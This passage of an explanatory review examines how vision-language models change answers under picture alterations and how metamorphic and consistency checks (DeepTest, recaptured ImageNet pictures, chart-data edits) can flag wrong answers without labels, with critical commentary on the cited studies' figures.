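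In our example, a move from (3, 1, 5) to (1.5, 2, 5) covers a distance of only 1.8, but the score falls from 2 to −0.5. With the same weights, a larger move of 4 in the third number left the score unchanged.

Jung and colleagues tested whether the direction of a change in the model's internal state matters. They collected the changes that accompanied flipped answers and found the eight directions that best summarised them. While the model wrote an answer about a new picture, they weakened its internal state along those directions whenever the margin was small. For robot scenes with altered exposure, this restored Qwen3-VL-8B's original answer in 67.3% of flipped cases, but it also changed 7.5% of the answers to unaltered pictures. In Gemma-3-12B, directions taken from alterations that hadn't flipped the answer worked less well in both comparisons. These results support the idea that drift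 in some directions matters more than drift in others, although the directions had to be estimated separately for each kind of alteration.

### Shrinking margins

The margin, which is the original answer's lead over its strongest rival, is more directly connected to the answer than drift is. Suppose increasing noise reduces the margin from 2.0 to 1.4, then 0.7, then −0.1. The answer flips only at the last step, but each earlier step brought it closer to flipping.

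Wani and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-VL-2B when they added noise to pictures or removed their fine or coarse detail. They show it on a few sample pictures. Some of it is unavoidable, because if the scores change smoothly as noise increases, a margin can't go from 2.0 to −0.1 without passing through the values in between. The pattern is a useful warning only if the pictures whose margins shrink under a mild change are the ones whose answers flip under a stronger one.

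In the same experiments, the average flip rate across 400 pictures was about 50%, whether the noise was fine, coarse or both. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model depends on coarse and fine detail together. But noise flipped only 2.9% of the answers in their separate test on 100 pictures. The questions differed, and the strength of the noise may have too, so 50% may not be a reliable estimate of how often ordinary noise changes an answer.

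Other studies give better evidence that margins predict flips. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small edits to French questions for six language models and divided the originally correct answers into four groups by margin. In every model, answers in the group with the smallest margins flipped to wrong most often. For pictures, Rosenfeld and colleagues report a correlation of 0.76 between a VLM's confidence and whether its answer stayed the same under every visual alteration.

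Even an answer with a large margin can change, though. In one example from Rosenfeld and colleagues, shifting a picture of butterflies by two pixels changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer from "yes" to "no". The model's probabilities swung widely across nearby shifts instead of staying near 0.5.

To test whether internal drift or loss of margin better predicts flips, researchers could mildly alter a set of pictures and record both measures for those whose answers stay the same. They could then alter those pictures more strongly and see which answers flip. Wani and colleagues don't report such a comparison, so their claim that internal drift comes well before a flip remains plausible but untested.

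### Larger models

On SEEDBench, the eight models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate, answer-like text | Image vulnerability, any alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.1% | 34.3% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
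| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

In every family, the smallest model was the least vulnerable. Flips in both directions were more common in larger models, so Wani and colleagues suggest that these models have "sharper" boundaries between answers. This could explain the difference, but they didn't measure the boundaries.

Some of the comparisons are also weak. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model's accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its steadiness may mean that it made little use of the pictures. The 32B model's low accuracy suggests that scoring the options is a poor way to test it, and Wani and colleagues don't rely on its results.

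Gemma 3's accuracy figures are inconsistent. The table gives 47.0% for the 4B model, but the published counts of right and wrong answers imply about 23%. By those counts, both model sizes got exactly 214 of 847 MMMU questions right. An error in the accuracy figures wouldn't affect the flip rates, which don't depend on the correct answers, but it would undermine the claim that Gemma's accuracy rises with size while its stability doesn't.

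Wani and colleagues also report that drift grows with size in Gemma 3. When the models answered in their own words, shifts moved the representation by 0.024 in the 4B model and 0.033 in the 12B model. But the distance between unrelated pictures, which the study uses as its yardstick, was also greater in the larger model (0.314 against 0.229). Drift was 10.5% of that distance in both models, so the larger model was no less stable under shifts on this measure.

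### Falling back on "no"

On POPE, alterations removed some of the model's false claims that an object was present. To find out why, Wani and colleagues asked the same questions about a blank image. The model nearly always answered "no", which suggests that this is its default without visual information. They then checked whether altering a real picture moved the answer towards "no", using the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". A negative value favours "no".

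An invented example shows how this could make answers more conservative. Suppose the default contributes −2 to this difference. A vague shape that resembles a cup adds 2.3, so the total is 0.3 and the model wrongly says "yes". If an alteration weakens the visual evidence by a fifth, the shape adds only 1.84, the total falls to −0.16 and the answer becomes "no". A clearly visible cup that added 5 before the alteration would now add 4, and the total of 2 would still give a "yes". But the model would also miss a real cup with evidence as weak as the vague shape's.

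Rotation and rescaling mostly made the model miss objects that it had found before. Painted text and crops more often made it report objects that weren't there, so altering an image doesn't generally make the model's answers more conservative.

The evidence that the model falls back on "no" is thin. Wani and colleagues report an average difference of about −0.96 after flips among the false claims. If this average covers only answers that went from "yes" to "no", it had to be negative, whatever caused the flips. Any disturbance will also correct some answers to false claims, because a wrong "yes" can only flip to "no". A stronger test would compare "yes" and "no" answers with equally small margins. If the "yes" answers flipped more often, that would support a pull towards "no".

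### What the tester must be able to see

Most of these measures need more than the model's answers. Margins require the probability of each option, drift requires the language model's internal values, and Dirichlet energy requires the vision tokens. In practice, the last two can be computed only for models whose weights are available. The five readings all come from the last layer, so Wani and colleagues concede that they can't tell whether drift began in the encoder, the connector or the language model. Finding out would require intervening on the individual stages.

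Closed models can still be tested for flips. Jung and colleagues report that slight changes in exposure flipped 9.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 21.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's on a set of science questions, but they could try their internal repair only on two open models. A user of a closed model can also run part of the blank-image test by sending a blank image with the same question. If altering a photograph changes the model's answer to the one it gives for the blank image, the model may have stopped relying on the photograph.

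## Can inconsistency reveal a wrong answer without a label?

Outside a benchmark, users have no correct answers to compare with the model's, but they can alter a picture and ask again. If both versions should get the same answer and the replies differ, at least one reply is wrong. Turning this into a useful error detector is harder, because the model sometimes changes its answer when the first one was right and often repeats a wrong one.

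### Testing a relation instead of an answer

Software testers looked for ways to find wrong answers without knowing the right ones long before anyone tested neural networks this way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, give the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. Checking that no shorter route exists is impractical in a large network. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. A tester can run the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program has a bug.

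This is metamorphic testing. When the right answer is unknown, the tester checks a relation that right answers must satisfy.

Chen and colleagues recommend further tests even when an answer looks right. In one example, a program searches for 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving it, and correctly finds 25 in sixth place. But a bug makes the program skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. If the tester then searches for the neighbours 18 and 40, the program reports that neither is in the list.

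*DeepRoad* (2018) defines the general form of a metamorphic relation by the same rule that Ding and colleagues use to define equivariance. For the sine function, one such relation is sin(−x) = −sin(x). Checking whether a predicted label stays the same when the image shifts by one pixel is therefore also a metamorphic test.

### Steering in rain and fog

In *DeepTest* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Tian, Jana and colleagues applied the method to driving. They took three neural networks, all from a public competition, that predict a steering angle from camera pictures. They added rain, fog or blur to the pictures, changed their brightness or shifted them slightly. None of this should change the steering angle much.

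The difficulty lies in deciding how much is too much, since a car can safely take slightly different angles through the same bend. A strict limit produces false alarms, and a loose one misses errors. Tian and colleagues accepted an angle for an altered picture if

(human driver's angle − model's angle)² ≤ λ × the model's mean squared error on the original pictures.

The number of violations depends heavily on the tolerance, λ. For simple alterations such as blur and small shifts, the count fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10, so a count of "errors found" means little unless λ is also reported.

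At λ = 5, the three networks together produced 6,339 violations. Tian and colleagues checked them by hand and judged only 130, about 2%, to be false alarms. But 4,112 of the violations came from one network in artificial fog, so the total mostly reflects a single severe weakness.

The rule also needs some labels, because it uses the human driver's steering angle for each original picture, but it doesn't require labels for the altered copies.

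A second rule excluded any simple alteration that raised a network's average error too much, because an alteration such as a large rotation may change the correct steering angle. This reduces false alarms but can hide a serious fault. If a certain blur made a network steer badly on nearly every picture, the average error would rise and the rule would exclude that blur.

### Flagging disagreement

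For a classifier or a VLM with fixed options, the simplest detector alters the picture several times and flags the original answer if any of the new answers differs. It raises a false alarm when a right answer changes under any alteration, and it misses a wrong answer that stays the same under every alteration.

The five response states in the earlier invented test of 100 images show how this works with one altered copy. The detector flags the 15 answers that changed. These are 9 of the 20 wrong answers and 6 of the 80 right ones, which are false alarms. The detector misses the 11 persistent errors because those answers did not change.

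Real alterations can do much worse. Wani and colleagues' counts for Qwen3-VL-2B imply that comparing the model's answers on each picture and on one copy rotated by 30 degrees would flag about 17% of the wrong answers and 9% of the right ones. Just over half of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 38% of all answers. This would beat picking answers at random but miss more than four in five errors.

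Using more copies catches more wrong answers but also raises more false alarms. To balance the two, a tester can flag an answer only if, for example, at least a quarter of the copies disagree with it.

The value of a flag also depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose a detector flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. On 1,000 pictures, a model with 80% accuracy gives 200 wrong answers. The detector flags 120 of them along with 80 right ones, so 60% of the flagged answers are wrong. A model with 98% accuracy gives only 20 wrong answers. The detector flags 12 of them along with 98 right ones, so only about 11% of the flagged answers are wrong.

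### Which pictures will fail when someone photographs them again?

Wei and colleagues also used altered copies, to look for the pictures on which a classifier is most likely to fail when they are captured by real cameras. Testing this directly takes a lot of work, because the pictures have to be displayed or printed and then photographed under many settings.

The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that already had such recaptures, from a screen under 54 conditions and from prints under 162. Wei and colleagues set aside half of the pictures for tuning. From the other 500, they kept the ones that each of their 44 classifiers had labelled correctly. They made 18 digitally corrupted copies of each picture, using nine alterations such as fog, blur and noise at two strengths. The score was the average probability of the correct label over those copies:

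U(x) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₈) ÷ 18

A low U means high risk. If a classifier gives two original pictures the same probability, 0.95, its confidence can't rank them. But if the probability averages 0.90 over the first picture's corrupted copies and 0.50 over the second's, the second picture has the lower U and is tested first.

They then asked what share of all the failures a tester would find by recapturing only the riskiest 20% of the pictures. The results for mild conditions, under which the classifiers averaged at least 40% accuracy, were:

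| Ranking by | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability under 18 corruptions (U) | 67% | 45% |
| Share of the 18 corrupted copies with the right label | 65% | 44% |
| Average probability under 18 shifts, rotations and similar changes | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the original picture | 58% | 36% |
| Share of the 18 shifts, rotations and similar changes with an unchanged label | 42% | 26% |

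Picking a fifth of the pictures at random would find about 20% of the failures. Even a perfect ranking would have found only 88% of the failures on screens and 64% on prints, because in many conditions more than a fifth of the pictures failed. The 45% found on prints is therefore about 70% of the most that any ranking could have found.

The last row shows the simple disagreement detector with gentle alterations, which did clearly worse than the original confidence. The same kind of count did almost as well as U when the alterations were corruptions, probably because the gentle changes caused too few errors. Only about 2% of the gently altered copies got a wrong label, compared with 6.5% for the weaker corruptions and 13.7% for the stronger ones. With so few errors, most pictures probably kept their label in all 18 gently altered copies and tied for the lowest disagreement count.

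The corruptions therefore differed from the gentle changes in strength as well as kind, so Wei and colleagues claim an advantage only for the set of corruptions they tested.

### Swapping the scores between pictures

U could have worked only because some classes are harder than others. If classifiers often fail on recaptured pictures of one dog breed, a low score for every picture of that breed would be useful even if it revealed nothing about the individual pictures.

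To check this, Wei and colleagues gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class. They measured the effect with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen picture that fails has a riskier score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Swapping the scores lowered AUROC from 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from 0.80 to 0.58 for prints, so nearly all of the useful information was specific to the individual picture.

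U's advantage over confidence almost disappeared in harder conditions. Where the classifiers averaged between 20% and 40% accuracy, U found 25% of the failures on screens and 27% on prints, compared with 24% and 25% for confidence. Below 20% accuracy, the difference was at most about 0.2 percentage points, because almost every picture failed and testing any fifth of them would find about a fifth of the failures.

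A more basic limit is that the experiment ranks only pictures that the classifier originally got right, and selecting them requires knowing the correct labels. For these pictures, the correct label is also the predicted one, so software could compute the same score for new pictures by tracking the predicted label's probability. But the experiment doesn't show whether such a score would find answers that were wrong from the start. A classifier that assigns a high probability to "wolf" for a picture of a husky may still do so under all 18 corruptions.

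Wei and colleagues found the gain over confidence again when they swapped the two halves of the collection. But both halves share the same models and camera settings, so other cameras or kinds of pictures could give different results. The 18 extra runs per picture are less of an obstacle, because six randomly chosen corruptions still gave 81% of the average gain over confidence for screens and 92% for prints. A single corruption was sometimes worse than confidence alone on screens.

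### A chart reader that doubles every value

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, worked out which persistent errors a given set of consistency checks must miss. They studied VLMs that answer questions about charts. A program draws each chart from a table of data, so it can redraw the chart in other colours and fonts, or change the data and calculate the new correct answer.

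Suppose a model reports double the true value of every bar. For a bar of height 10, it answers 20. The tester doesn't know that 10 is correct, but does know how each edit should change the answer:

| Edit to the chart | True value after the edit | Model's new answer | What the first answer of 20 implies | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colours and fonts | 10 | 20 | 20 | no |
| Every value multiplied by 3 | 30 | 60 | 3 × 20 = 60 | no |
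| 5 added to every value | 15 | 30 | 20 + 5 = 25 | yes |

Restyling the chart doesn't reveal the error because the model doubles the value in every style. Tripling the data doesn't reveal it either, since doubling and then tripling gives the same number as tripling and then doubling. Adding 5 to the data does reveal it. If the true value is 10, the model reads 20 from the original chart, so a consistent answer for the new chart would be 25, but the model doubles 15 and answers 30.

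In general, let e(a) be the model's answer when the true answer is a, and let φ(a) be the true answer after the edit. The model answers e(φ(a)) for the edited chart, while its first answer implies φ(e(a)). The check misses the error exactly when

e(φ(a)) = φ(e(a)).

In that case the error and the edit commute, meaning their order doesn't matter. Restyling doesn't change the true answer, so φ(a) = a, and every stable error satisfies the equation. Using more restyled copies can't help reveal such an error, and neither can adding restyling to a set of data edits.

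### Why two edits are enough for some errors

An affine error multiplies the true value by one constant and adds another, so e(a) = αa + β. A model that doubles every value has α = 2 and β = 0, and one that always reports 7 too much has α = 1 and β = 7. A perfect model has α = 1 and β = 0.

If the tester multiplies the data by c, the two sides of the equation differ by

(αca + β) − c(αa + β) = β(1 − c).

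This is zero only if β = 0, provided that c isn't 1. If the tester instead adds a constant δ other than zero, the difference is

(α(a + δ) + β) − (αa + β + δ) = δ(α − 1),

which is zero only if α = 1. An affine error that passes both checks must therefore have β = 0 and α = 1, which means that there is no error. Each edit also covers for the other. The model that adds 7 answers 17 for the bar of 10 and 22 after the tester adds 5, exactly as expected. After the tester multiplies the data by 3, it answers 37 instead of the expected 51.

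The proof assumes that the tester notices every difference, however small. In their experiments, Khanbayov and Kurban allowed numerical answers to be off by 5%, so the check can miss some errors. If the bar in the example stood at 1,000, the doubling model would answer 2,000 before the edit and 2,010 after it, where 2,005 is expected. The difference is only 0.25%, so the model would pass. To catch this error, the constant has to be large enough compared with the values in the chart.

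### Why swapping two labels is not enough

Other questions ask for a label, such as "Which country has the tallest bar?". Suppose a model always confuses France and Spain. When France has the tallest bar, the model answers "Spain". If the tester swaps the two labels in the chart, the correct answer becomes Spain and the model answers "France". The answer changed with the labels, as it should, so the model passes the check even though both answers are wrong. This happens because the model's error swaps the same two labels as the tester does, and the order of the two swaps doesn't affect the result.

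Moving every label one place along exposes this error. Suppose France becomes Spain, Spain becomes Italy, and so on, with the last label becoming the first. The tallest bar now belongs to Spain, but the model answers "France". To be consistent with its first answer, "Spain", it would have had to answer "Italy".

A model can consistently mix up m labels in m! ways, counting the case with no error. A swap of two labels misses 2 × (m − 2)! of these, because the pair can stay as it is or trade places while the other labels mix freely. A move by one place misses only the m cases in which the model shifts every label by the same number of places. With six labels, the swap misses 48 of the 720 cases and the move misses 6. The move misses fewer cases than the swap when there are five or more labels, the same number when there are four, and more when there are three.

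Khanbayov and Kurban state in their abstract that no set of swaps can find every such error, but their proof covers only repeated swaps of the same pair. Suppose the tester also swaps Spain with Italy. When France has the tallest bar, the model in the example still answers "Spain", but its first answer implies that it should now answer "Italy", so the mismatch exposes the error. With three or more labels, if the tester swapped enough different pairs instead of relying on one, no consistent mix-up could pass the test for every possible correct answer.

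### The test on 150 charts

Khanbayov and Kurban tried both edits on the same 150 charts with six labels. Moving every label along flagged 66 charts (44.0%), while swapping two labels flagged 8 (5.3%). Sixty charts were flagged only by the move and two only by the swap, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The paper says that the eightfold increase in flags matches the theory almost exactly, since 48 ÷ 6 is also 8. This match looks like a coincidence, because 48 and 6 are the numbers of errors that the swap and the move miss. If all 720 ways of mixing up the labels were equally likely, the swap would still catch at least some instances of 93% of them, and the move 99%, so the theory gives no reason to expect eight times as many flags.

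A simpler explanation may account for much of the gap. A swap leaves four of the six labels in place, so the correct answer often stays the same and the model may give it again, whereas moving all six labels always changes the correct answer. Moving all six also gives the model more chances to make a new mistake. The published result doesn't separate flags on wrong answers from flags on right ones.

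### How many wrong answers did the edits find?

The main experiment tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 900 charts, and the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly. Khanbayov and Kurban first redrew each chart in eight styles and measured how well the answers agreed. The agreement score was at least 0.75 for 623 charts, and the model's answer was wrong for 97 of them.

By these figures, flagging the other 277 answers would have found about 176 of the 273 wrong answers, or 64%, while also flagging 16% of the right ones. Restyling alone is therefore a useful detector, much better than the rotation test on photographs, but it misses the 97 wrong answers with high agreement.

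Each chart then received up to three edits, such as multiplying the data, adding a constant, swapping two labels or deleting the tallest bar. The detector flagged any answer that passed fewer than half of its checks. This caught 53.6% of the 97 errors and wrongly flagged 14% of the right answers. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging answers to which the model gave a low probability caught 25.8%. Two methods that ask the same question repeatedly with random sampling caught 23.1% and 25.6%, but they were run on only a third of the charts.

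The 14% false-alarm rate is uncertain, because an appendix gives 4.0% for what appears to be the same threshold on two of the three sets of charts. The third set would need a rate of about 34% to bring the average to 14%, which seems unlikely. The detection rate on those two sets is 50.0%, which hardly differs from the overall rate.

Individual edits behaved roughly as the theory predicts:

| Edit | Errors flagged, out of those tested |
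|---|---|
| Multiply the data | 57 of 64 |
| Add a constant | 48 of 64 |
| Delete the tallest bar | 4 of 24 |
| Swap two labels | 2 of 31 |
| Change the axis range | 13 of 97 |

Changing the axis range doesn't change the correct answer, so it shouldn't have flagged any stable errors. The 13 flags suggest that some of the errors weren't stable after all.

The detection rate also varied sharply by chart type. The detector caught all 37 stable errors on pie charts but only 1 of 30 on grouped bar charts, so a collection with fewer pie charts would have given an overall rate much lower than 53.6%. What an edit can find also depends on the mistakes a model tends to make. Two other models had similar overall rates (58.2% and 52.5%), but in one of them, InternVL2-8B, the label swap alone caught 52.5% of the errors.

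### What the theory assumes

If the tester doesn't have the data behind a chart, software must first recover it from the picture. Khanbayov and Kurban tried this on 230 charts from ChartQA, a public set of questions about real charts, and recovered the data for 218. They then redrew the charts with doubled values. GPT-4o's answers before and after the change were inconsistent in 47.5% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4's in 22.0%. Both are older models, and the trial doesn't report how many of the inconsistencies involved a wrong first answer. Used alone, this edit would miss a model that doubles every value it reads, because its two answers would still be consistent.

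Photographs have no underlying table of data, but some changes to them still have a predictable effect. For example, mirroring a photograph moves a cup from left to right. Mirroring can't expose a model that always confuses left and right, because the model's answer still switches sides as expected. A swap can't expose the France and Spain mix-up for the same reason.

The theory also assumes that the model makes the same error on the original and the edited chart. As support, Khanbayov and Kurban sorted 200 wrong answers by hand and found that each was either affine (151) or a label mix-up (49). The edits caught 92.1% of the affine group and 29.8% of the label group. But any single wrong number fits the affine form. If the true value is 10 and the model answers 13, the error can be described as adding 3. Showing that the error is affine would require finding the same constants in several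 charts with different values.

Finally, the edited chart should be as hard to read as the original. This held for three of the five edits, but the other two made charts easier to read. Accuracy was 3.8 to 8.4 percentage points higher after adding a constant and 6.9 to 12.5 points higher after deleting the tallest bar. If an edit makes a chart easier, the model may misread the original and read the edited version correctly. The mismatch then exposes a real error, but for a reason outside the theory. An edit that made the chart harder would raise false alarms on right answers.

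The proofs warrant some caution because the researchers disclose in an appendix that an AI system drafted them and that they had yet to derive them independently. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they write that they have verified the proofs. The affine proof is short enough to check by hand, as above.

### Cost, access and coverage

The detectors need different things from the tester and leave different errors undetected:

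| Detector | Extra runs per picture | What the tester needs | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the original answer | 0 | probabilities | confident ones |
| Asking again with random sampling | 8 | answers | ones the model keeps repeating |
| Restyling the chart | 8 | answers and a way to redraw the chart | ones that don't depend on style |
| Average probability under corruption | 18 | probabilities | ones that stay confident under corruption |
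| Editing the data | up to 3 | answers and the chart's data | ones that commute with the edits |

The run counts are those used in the experiments, and fewer runs might be enough. Among the methods that need extra runs, data edits use the fewest resources if the data is already available. They also work on closed models because they need only the model's answers. Margins and internal drift can also warn of errors, but they require more access to the model and can't reveal a wrong answer that is stable.

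Combining detectors helps when they miss different errors. In the chart experiment, restyling alone had an AUROC of 0.788, data edits alone 0.881, and the two together 0.906. The combination requires 11 extra runs per chart.

### What a passed check leaves open

Chen and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that when one program checks another's output, a rejected output is wrong, but an accepted one may still be wrong. In vision models, an inconsistency is weaker evidence that the original answer is wrong, because the new answer may be the wrong one.

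A consistency check tests whether a model's answers fit together, and wrong answers can fit together too. Requiring the answer to change when the input is changed catches a model that always answers "no", but misses any error where the wrong answers still change as required.

In the chart experiment, about 30% of all answers were wrong, compared with 16% of the 623 that agreed across styles. The data edits caught 52 of these 97 stable errors and missed 45. If they also removed 14% of the right answers in this group, about 9% of the answers that passed both checks were still wrong. For grouped bar charts, passing the data edits was almost no evidence that an answer was right, since 29 of the 30 stable errors also passed.
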